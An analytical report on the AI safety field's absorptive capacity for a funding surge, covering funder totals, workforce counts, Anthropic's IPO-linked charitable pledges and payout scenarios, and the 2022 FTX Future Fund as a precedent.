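# Absorptive capacity of the AI safety field for a large funding surge

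## How AI safety is funded and what absorptive capacity means

AI safety is research, testing and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either by acting against its developers' intentions or through human misuse. Charitable donors pay for most of this work outside the AI companies and a few government bodies. Until 2024 they gave at most a few hundred million dollars a year, but their giving has since risen steeply. The stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could multiply it again, because its founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity. How much good the extra money does depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount it can spend in a year before the value of each extra dollar falls below what funders accept.

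Technical researchers study how a model's internal computations produce its answers (interpretability), how to train a model to pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), and how to limit the damage if that training fails (control). Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and for deception. Policy groups draft rules and advise governments. The AI governance *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, invites work on law, international coordination and the technical side of regulation. Training programmes bring new people into the field. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors.

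### How much donors give

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, reported in its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

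The best count of funding for the whole field comes from Manifund, a nonprofit platform where donors fund projects in public. Its staff use grant databases, job postings and private communications, and guess where they have to. The rows in the 1 November 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
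|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and to other donors | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from a dozen or more donors | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's giving, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
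| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | not yet open | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast fund with several donors | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M |
| Four smaller funders | Including Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $7M | $33M |

The 2026 column probably overstates funding. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Some money is also counted twice, such as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot regrants it, though Manifund doubts that this changes the totals much.

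Estimates of AI safety funding differ even for a single funder in a past year. Coefficient's main AI fund shows $324 million of grants in 2025, and Manifund reaches $409 million by adding a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million, without naming either fund or mentioning policy work. Its public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organization called Resolution. For 2024, the Longterm Wiki cites an estimate of $110–130 million, less than Coefficient says it committed by itself. In a talk the following year, Manifund (2025) put safety spending at roughly $100–500 million a year. Together, these figures suggest a total of around $500 million for 2025, with an error of perhaps $100 million or more either way.

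These figures are mostly commitments, which grantees often spend over several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A funder can commit a billion dollars in 2026 while its grantees spend a good part of it in 2027 and 2028. Commitments therefore measure how much funders are willing to give, which is more than the field has managed to use so far.

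### How many people do the work

The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, is in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author used an AI research tool to search for organizations, then visited their websites and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. The post counts 620 full-time equivalents at 68 active technical organizations and 489 at 45 policy, advocacy and other non-technical ones. The total is roughly 1,100, compared with the same author's estimate of 400 in 2022. The technical workforce grew by about 21 per cent a year on the best-fitting curve.

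Readers of the post found both overcounts and undercounts. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the post lists with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 people and once with 40. An academic objected that the method finds only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses much of the work in universities and in China. He expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount, and the figures for the big AI companies suggest that he was right. The technical table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimated the companies' safety staff. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's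 rounding error*, gives about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including some 200 at OpenAI. The two counts surely use different definitions of safety work, and neither definition is very precise.

The careers organization 80,000 Hours says "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki page. So 1,100 is best taken as a count of the staff of self-described safety organizations in late 2025, and the wider field may be several times larger.

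No comparable count exists for 2026. But if the technical workforce kept growing by 21 per cent a year, it grew by less than 50 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while Coefficient's yearly commitments grew about sixfold.

### Who pays

Most AI safety funding comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which researched and recommended grants for Good Ventures to pay. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to signal that it now works for other donors too. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and roughly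 half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 goes to global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

Benjamin Todd, who had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024) that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures. Manifund's later table puts Coefficient's share at 72 per cent of the total for 2025 and 54 per cent of the expected total for 2026. Only part of this fall is diversification, because Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round and is also backing Lightcone Commons. Much of the rest of the fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, a figure that Manifund estimated. In the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, its compiler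 noted that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new donors.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it raised over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes. Coefficient also told Transformer, a news site it funds, that it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors for global health in recent years (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*).

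Dependence on one donor leaves funding gaps that have little to do with the quality of the projects. According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, and more than 20 think tanks outside the United States were wary of appearing to be influenced by an American organization. Open Philanthropy had earlier warned, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that it would set a higher bar for grants that drew on the foundation's limited "bandwidth", meaning the time and energy that being such a large funder took. Because of these gaps, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* claims that Coefficient Giving can offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The gaps are real, but the claim comes from an appeal for donors, and nobody outside Coefficient has checked it.

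Among the smaller sources, Longview designs giving plans for wealthy clients and moves most of its money through recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86 per cent of its $34 million that year went to AI. Governments mostly pay for their own staff, at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, though some give grants. The UK institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and several philanthropies contribute. In the US, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. AI companies separately fund their own safety teams. Manifund's totals exclude the salaries of these teams and of government staff.

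### Legal forms of giving

US tax law limits how different organizations can spend this money. Most American research nonprofits are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after a section of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the organizations may lobby only a little and must stay out of election campaigns. A private foundation such as Good Ventures is a 501(c)(3) endowed by one family or company, and its rules are tighter. It must pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year, and heavy taxes deter it from funding any lobbying. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit and do some election work as long as elections are not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction.

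A donor-advised fund is an account at a 501(c)(3) sponsor. The donor takes the deduction in the year that cash or shares go in, then recommends grants to charities later. Federal law sets no deadline for those grants, so a newly rich employee can collect the whole tax benefit at once and leave the money in the account for a decade before any of it reaches safety researchers. Manifund runs as a donor-advised fund.

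### Absorptive capacity, the funding bar and the marginal dollar

Suppose a funder receives ten proposals in a year, each for $1 million, and scores them by the good it expects per dollar: 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Its funding bar is the lowest score it will fund, which it sets by what the money could do in another cause or a later year. If the bar is 5, seven projects pass, and absorptive capacity is $7 million a year. Capacity would be $4 million with a bar of 10 and $8 million with a bar of 3, so an estimate of capacity is useful only if readers know the bar it assumes.

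The marginal return is the good done by the last dollar spent. At $7 million it is 5, while the average return is almost 11. If the funder paid for all ten projects, the average would still be above 8, but the last million would do only a twentieth as much good per dollar as the first. A donor who judges what another million would achieve by the field's best successes will therefore overestimate it.

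The binding constraint is whichever input (money, people or ideas) would raise output most if there were a little more of it. A funder with $4 million is short of money, since another million would buy a project worth 8. A funder with $10 million and a bar of 5 is short of proposals, and one new idea worth 9 would help it more than any amount of money. If its staff can read only five proposals a year, their time is the constraint, no matter how much money or how many good ideas are available.

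Funders have named each of these limits. Todd thought in late 2024 that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that few proposals were above the bar despite years of searching. Coefficient said in September 2026 that staff time was the main thing holding it back, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same case about the few advisers wealthy donors rely on. These views are compatible because the constraint can differ between a think tank in Washington and an interpretability laboratory, and can change within a year or two.

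Absorptive capacity also depends on who is giving the money. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives because it evaluates the companies' models. A private foundation cannot fund an election campaign, even a highly rated one. Different donors can therefore fund different subsets of the ten projects, and adding up their budgets overstates what the field can absorb if they all want to fund the same seven.

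The term "absorptive capacity" came from the study of foreign aid. In the 1960s development economists used it for the amount of investment a poor country could take in before the return fell below an acceptable rate, given its engineers, officials and roads. It became prominent again around 2005, when rich governments promised large increases in aid and critics doubted that ministries and clinics could use the money. The older definition was weak because it treated a country's engineers and roads as fixed, when aid can pay to train engineers and build roads, which raises the limit. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned wiki page that applies the term to AI safety, likewise suggests combining money with deliberate training of researchers.

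Suppose the seventh of the ten projects, which scores 5, is a training programme whose graduates submit two new proposals a year later, each scoring 9. If the other proposals recur, capacity at the same bar rises from $7 million to $9 million. The programme was also worth more than its score, which left out what the graduates would go on to do. Absorptive capacity is therefore a yearly rate that this year's spending can raise for next year, though only so fast, because training and hiring take time. Coefficient Giving applies this reasoning when it says that money received today is worth more than the same money in two years, and that it is building up the field now partly so that later donors will have something to fund. BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

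It is harder to establish whether the additions are as good as what came before. Coefficient says it still turns down many good proposals, which would mean it has kept its standards while its commitments grew sixfold. But outsiders mostly see the totals, which would rise whether there were more good projects or lower standards.

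## How much money could reach AI safety, and when

The fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna has paid for most of the growth in AI safety funding so far. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 created several more fortunes, and their owners have promised much of the money to charity. At the offer price of $83 a share, the founders' and staff's pledges and a charitable fund the company set up are worth about $250 billion in total. AI safety will probably get only a small part of that in any one year, because the donors can change their minds, support other causes and take as long as they like to give.

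### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

The largest promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. An Associated Press report on KSL's website valued this at $112 billion at the offer price, and the founders' holdings support that figure. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* gives six of the seven holdings, taken from the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The six founders own between 240.6 million and 244 million shares each, or 1.45 billion together. The pledge would come to $112 billion if the seventh owned about 233 million, which fits with Mint's report that only five founders own more than the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has 240.6 million.

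Anthropic's founders can withdraw their giving pledges. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds shares of its own. The company has some 5,300 employees, and about half take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every one that newer staff pledge. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match staff pledges made before 30 September.

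TechCrunch estimated that the staff's own pledges were worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share. The match estimate is more reliable because it is based on the company's reserve. Under the matching terms, staff would have pledged about 183 million shares, worth $15 billion at the offer price, if every match were three for one, and 550 million shares, worth $46 billion, if every match were one for one. TechCrunch's estimate works out at about 240 million shares, towards the low end of that range. This is plausible because the early employees who get the better rate probably also hold the most stock.

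The third source is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It holds 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total once options and other promised shares are counted. The board may add another 2 percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by 50 per cent, starting at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, but has otherwise settled little about who will receive the money. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reported in October that the company still had to finish the fund's governance rules and get stockholder approval for the fund.

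| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | What stands between the shares and a charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Founders can revoke it |
| Staff pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $20 billion | Staff must carry out their pledges |
| Company match | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Depends on staff giving first |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | Anthropic chooses when and to whom |

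TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion covers the last three rows at $95 a share and leaves out the founders. Faisal's total of $144 billion seems to be the value of the same shares at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, although he describes the founders' pledge as part of the pool. At the offer price, the three rows come to $136 billion, and adding the founders brings the total to $248 billion. That is about 18 per cent of Anthropic's shares, reasonably close to the "roughly 20 percent" the company says it will dedicate to the public good.

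### From a pledge to a yearly flow

A charity cannot spend a valuation, so the useful quantity is dollars per year:

yearly flow = pledged wealth × share realised × share going to AI safety ÷ years of spending

The share realised is the part of the pledge that donors eventually give, after any fall in the share price and any changes of mind. If the founders realise half of their $112 billion pledge, direct a tenth of that to AI safety and spread it over ten years, the field would get $0.56 billion a year. If they realise 80 per cent, direct 30 per cent of that to AI safety and spread it over five years, the field would get $5.4 billion a year.

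Both sets of inputs are illustrative, and nobody has the data to turn them into forecasts. Manifund puts the field's total funding at about $566 million for 2025 and expects $1.85 billion for 2026. The lower flow is as much as the field received in 2025 and would add about 30 per cent to the 2026 total. The higher flow, which would come from seven people, is nearly three times the 2026 total.

The two results differ by a factor of almost ten. The choice of cause accounts for a factor of three, the speed of giving for two and the share realised for only 1.6. So the headline value of the pledge matters less than which causes the founders support and how soon they give. Staff pledges and the company match, worth $66 billion together, would add $0.33 billion a year with the cautious inputs and $3.2 billion with the generous ones. The formula is harder to apply to the Public Benefit Fund because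 Anthropic has not committed any of it to AI safety.

The share price still matters, and it has already moved a lot. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* gives an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the stock fell as low as $75.61 five days later before closing at $81.91. The value of the founders' pledge therefore ranged from $102 billion to $150 billion over four trading days. The price, at about 40 times the past year's sales, also depends on a great deal of future growth. If the AI industry slows down, the founders, the staff and the fund will all have less to give at the same time.

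### Estimates for all causes

The best-known attempt to add up the new money is by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that AI wealth would add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, across all causes. She called it "napkin math", and it has three parts:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, at a valuation of $850 billion, was worth about $220 billion.
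- Anthropic's founders owned about 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion, and 80 per cent of that was about $90 billion.
- Employees' charitable accounts held perhaps $60 billion. She scaled this up cautiously from an earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, made when Anthropic's valuation was $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion, and she assumed the owners would want to spend 10 per cent of it a year. For her higher figure of about $100 billion a year, she assumed that both companies double in value and that donors aim to spend 15 per cent. For comparison, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

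Six months later her figures for Anthropic look a little low. The founders own closer to 10 per cent of the company than 13, but its higher valuation more than offsets this, and she wrote before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. The spending rate is much less certain. She defended 10 per cent as conservative because foundations pay out 5–9 per cent of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25 per cent. She was also careful to call the result intended spending. She thinks American charities could absorb another $50 billion a year without much trouble, but that donors will not spend it unless they find enough projects they like.

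*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a reply from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, disputes the spending rate. It quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, as saying that the ultra-wealthy give away about 1.2 per cent of their assets a year. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10 per cent or more. Geneva Global expects the new donors to behave much like the old ones. At Allardice's rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield about $4.4 billion a year, an eighth of her lower figure.

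That comparison is too harsh on her estimate as a whole. The 1.2 per cent is a share of everything that rich people own, and most of them have not promised to give away 80 per cent of it. Ransohoff's pool contains only money meant for charity, and more than half of it already belongs to a nonprofit. The objection is stronger against the founders' pledge, which is still private wealth. Their shares are worth about $140 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1.2 per cent of that each year, all causes together would receive $1.7 billion. AI safety would get $170 million of that at a 10 per cent share and about $500 million at 30 per cent. Even the larger figure is slightly below the cautious result from the formula.

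Whether these donors give faster than their predecessors depends largely on how urgent they think the problem is. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their money, but he expected people who see both great danger and great promise in AI to move sooner. Someone who thinks the next five years will decide how AI turns out has little reason to set up a foundation designed to last a century. The founders have not published a schedule for their giving, however, so it is not yet clear whether they will move faster.

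### When the money could arrive

Little of the money can arrive before spring 2027. Insiders at a newly listed company usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's lets some employees and insiders sell a portion from the first day of trading, and releases more after each of several earnings announcements. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring, according to the Associated Press. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold shares worth over $280 million to the underwriting banks the day after the debut, about 1.4 per cent of what each owned.

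Once staff can move their shares, many will probably put them into donor-advised funds first, because the immediate deduction can reduce the tax on the stock they sell. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects young AI workers to give quickly. He may be right, though his business depends on people opening accounts.

How much the delay matters depends on the payout rate. Suppose staff and the company match put $33 billion into such accounts in 2027, half of what they have promised. Suppose also that donors intend a tenth of it, $3.3 billion, for AI safety. Ignoring investment growth, if they grant 20 per cent of the remaining balance each year, safety groups receive about $660 million in the first year, $530 million in the second and $420 million in the third, and about a third of the money remains after five years. At 5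 per cent a year, the groups receive $165 million in the first year, and more than three quarters remains after five years.

Ransohoff's average of 20–25 per cent supports the faster path, but it may be a poor guide here because it includes people who add money and make grants every year. Their habits differ from those of someone who makes a single very large deposit for tax reasons. New donors also need time or good advice to decide what to support. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

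The Public Benefit Fund could in principle pay out sooner, since Anthropic controls it, but it has no deadline. Unlike a private foundation, a company-owned fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* in The New Indian Express. Outsiders will therefore depend on Anthropic to disclose how fast the fund spends, and the company has promised to report on the fund's activities.

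### How much will go to other causes

No one has published a breakdown by cause, so the 10 and 30 per cent in the formula rest on indirect evidence. Some of it favours AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organizations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10 per cent of their income through Giving What We Can, which has roots in that movement, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. But that is about one employee in a hundred, and they can choose which charities to support.

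Effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, whose founders share much of the effective altruist outlook, divides its budget about equally between AI safety and global health. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more future funding for global health. Anthropic's founders are unlikely to favour AI safety much more strongly than Coefficient does, so half is a reasonable ceiling for the share of their giving that goes to it. Even 30 per cent would make AI safety one of their main causes.

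Most of the gifts announced so far have gone to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, separately from the fund, and has committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers. It has also suggested that the fund might make direct payments to groups of people or large donations to established nonprofits. At least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US government savings scheme for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

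Other charities are also preparing for the money, and some can absorb far more of it than AI safety can. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investment this year to build a phone supply chain so that it can reach many more recipients. It can grow without first training new researchers. A donor who wants to give away a billion dollars in 2028 but finds few safety projects above the funding bar can easily give to these charities instead. How much of the money goes to AI safety therefore depends partly on how many good projects the field can offer by the time the stock becomes available.

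Some safety groups will turn down the money. METR's funding rules, for example, exclude both the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' personal gifts.

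## The FTX Future Fund in 2022, an earlier funding surge

AI safety has already had one very large donor arrive at short notice. In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened the Future Fund, aiming to give away as much as $1 billion in its first year. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's whole team resigned. The fund is the closest precedent for the Anthropic money because it also depended on a few newly rich people with ties to effective altruism. Its staff published detailed figures on how they tried to spend quickly.

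### The launch and the target

In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion if it found enough outstanding projects. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, so AI safety shared the budget with pandemic prevention, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

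According to *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022), even the minimum of $100 million a year would put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), until then the largest funder of effective altruist projects. Four people ran the fund: Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, who had made similar grants at Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and Will MacAskill, one of the originators of effective altruism. A fifth, Avital Balwit, had joined by the summer.

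The team was too small to study every project closely, so Beckstead and his colleagues treated 2022 as an experiment in giving money away at scale. Their main question was which methods would still work with a much larger budget.

### Three channels for the money

The first method was an open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. The fund published a long list of projects it wanted somebody to start, and it received more than 1,700 applications.

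The second was regranting, in which the fund gave selected people a budget to grant on their own judgment. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars for each of the first 21 regrantors, to spend within about six months. Regrantors had to find projects themselves, and the fund paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants. By early April the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for their grants. Another 50 or more people could recommend grants but had no budget.

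The third channel was grants that the staff found themselves. By the end of June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. This total excludes the FTX Foundation's other programmes and Bankman-Fried's political spending.

| Channel | Source of proposals | Grants | Dollars | Grants of $500,000 or more | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26–27M | 14 | 15, worth $5M |
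| Regranting | Over 100 regrantors | 168 | $31M | 11 | 60, worth $11M |
| Staff-led | The fund's own team | 25 | $73M | 16 | 1, worth $5M |
| All | | 262 | $132M | 41 | 76, worth $20M |

The fund passed its minimum target in four months, at a pace of about $400 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed almost that much in August 2026 alone.

The surge was large for effective altruism as a whole but much smaller for AI safety, which got about 15 per cent of the money, or $20 million. The share was about 35 per cent among regrantors and 7 per cent in the staff-led grants, where a single AI project received $5 million. A few grants in other categories also helped AI safety, such as $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and hosted an office for effective altruist groups. But the AI total is less than a third of Epoch AI's recent three-year grant from Coefficient.

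More than half of the $132 million went to the 25 staff-led grants. Beckstead's team had expected other funders to support the best of these projects anyway, and had not expected staff-led grantmaking to grow much. One of the largest grants, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, which still had to find projects for the money before the field could use it.

The amount spent depended more on the size of the grants than on their number. The 41 largest grants totaled $109 million, while the 119 smallest, each under $50,000, totaled only $2 million. Small grants to students and career changers can bring people into a field cheaply, but a funder could make thousands of them a year and still have most of a billion dollars left.

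### How the fund moved so fast, and what it cost

The fund usually answered regrantors within 72 hours. It once took less than a day to approve $175,000 for Braden Leach, a law graduate who had to answer a law firm's job offer and chose biosecurity research instead. The open call was slower, but most applicants heard back within about two weeks of the deadline. About 12 per cent of applications took longer because they were complex, late, unfamiliar or expensive.

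In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, published in May, Beckstead denied the common belief that such speed meant there were hardly any checks. A typical grant needed a recommendation, a check for legal, reputational and other risks, a second staff member's support and a final sign-off, with expert review where relevant. For regrants, however, the staff looked mainly for possible harm and left the regrantor to judge how much good a project would do. They thought they would have been happy to fund about 80 per cent of the regranted dollars without this deference. The remaining $6 million or so rested more heavily on individual regrantors' opinions. That money may have been wasted, or may have gone to good projects that the regrantors understood better than the staff did.

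The fund could also work quickly because more than a dozen outside advisers helped. Beckstead particularly thanked Open Philanthropy's staff. Two people read every application to the open call, and at least two other experts read most of the successful ones. Getting this kind of help would be much harder when every funder is expanding at once, as they are in 2026, than when one expands and the others stay the same size.

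The staff could reject most applications quickly because they had little to do with the fund's aims, but the open call still took twice as much staff time as the team had hoped. The staff spent much of their time on borderline cases. First reviewers gave about 340 applications, 20 per cent of the total, a score of at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported about 60 of these, or 18 per cent. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. To save time, the fund gave no feedback to the great majority of rejected applicants, which left some unsure whether the problem was their idea or their application.

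Administrators at several universities lacked information they needed about the foundation. In a comment on the launch announcement, a research office at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that it could not confirm the FTX Foundation's status as a 501(c)(3), which it had to do before accepting the fund's limit on overhead charges. Staff at Santa Cruz asked for basic details so that they could register the foundation as a sponsor. Individuals and small nonprofits have fewer such rules, so they can accept quick grants more easily than universities, where many of the researchers work.

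### The free-spending debate

By spring 2022, effective altruists were arguing about the movement's money. The movement had been frugal early on, but its groups were now paying for flights, retreats and restaurant dinners. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, one member recalled living on about $12,000 a year after university and found it surreal that they could now apply for a salary five times that.

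The most prominent criticism was Rosenfeld's *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022). He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile but saw two dangers. The first was that outsiders, and some committed members, would see the movement as wasteful and self-serving. People who had joined because a few thousand dollars can save a life might leave when they saw students flown across the Atlantic for a conference.

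He also worried that money would distort people's judgment. A first-year student who started a university group could get paid work, free travel and invitations to retreats, and so had little reason to question the group's ideas. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who doubted longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a top priority, but went along with it because of the money. If money made everyone else's judgment less reliable, the movement would depend more heavily on a few grantmakers.

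Others thought frugality had been the mistake. The commenter evhub said the community's earlier reluctance to spend had made him doubt that its members took their ideals seriously. Ben West, who hired for effective altruist organizations, said more candidates asked why pay was not far above market rates than why it was so high. Benjamin Todd argued that frugality had worked as a signal of altruism because it was hard to fake. But he said it also put off people with families or from poor backgrounds, and made groups refuse purchases that were clearly worthwhile. He wanted other signals, such as giving away 10 per cent of one's income or taking on ambitious projects that might fail.

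The Future Fund's existence was an argument for spending, because effective altruism had already inspired one multibillionaire and even a small chance of finding another could justify many student retreats. The argument lost its best example when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Critics blamed the FTX Foundation for much of this spending. Beckstead replied that the foundation was not the main funder of the activities they seemed to have in mind and had done little community-building until very recently. By the end of June, though, effective altruism was the fund's largest category, at $34 million. About $14 million of that went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran conferences and supported student groups.

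Most proposals for guarding against misuse concerned the people receiving money. One commenter on Rosenfeld's post wanted outside reviews of organizations' impact, tests of altruism in hiring and perhaps a whistleblowing system. Another commenter, on Beckstead's post, asked whether it had been wise to put FTX in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism, but nobody at the fund answered.

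### The collapse

FTX had passed its customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, and could not return the money when customers rushed to withdraw it in early November. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, as Fortune (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They questioned the "legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it. Organizations that had expected money did not know whether they would receive it. Fortune (2022) contacted some of them, including Our World in Data, a research site that had been offered support.

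Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk. In a US bankruptcy, the people managing the failed company can sue to recover payments from its last two years if it was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. Grants almost by definition bring the donor nothing of similar value, and the fund had made all of its grants in less than nine months. Grantees therefore faced demands to return money they might already have spent on salaries, and could either fight the claims or settle them. Transformer confirms that grants were clawed back.

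The collapse also hurt projects that FTX had never funded. During the boom, people had left other careers to work on AI safety. The Future Fund alone had paid for more than 30 people to change careers or develop new skills by the end of June. After the collapse, funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but many of the new people still wanted to work in the field. They applied to the remaining funders, so grants became harder to get.

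For example, of the ten $1 million proposals in the first section, a funder with $7 million could support those scoring 5 or higher. If a boom brings in three new projects that score 9 and the new donor then disappears, the same $7 million goes to the projects scoring 20, 15, 12 and 10 and the three 9s, so the bar rises from 5 to 9. The older projects that scored 8, 6 and 5 lose their funding even though they are as good as before.

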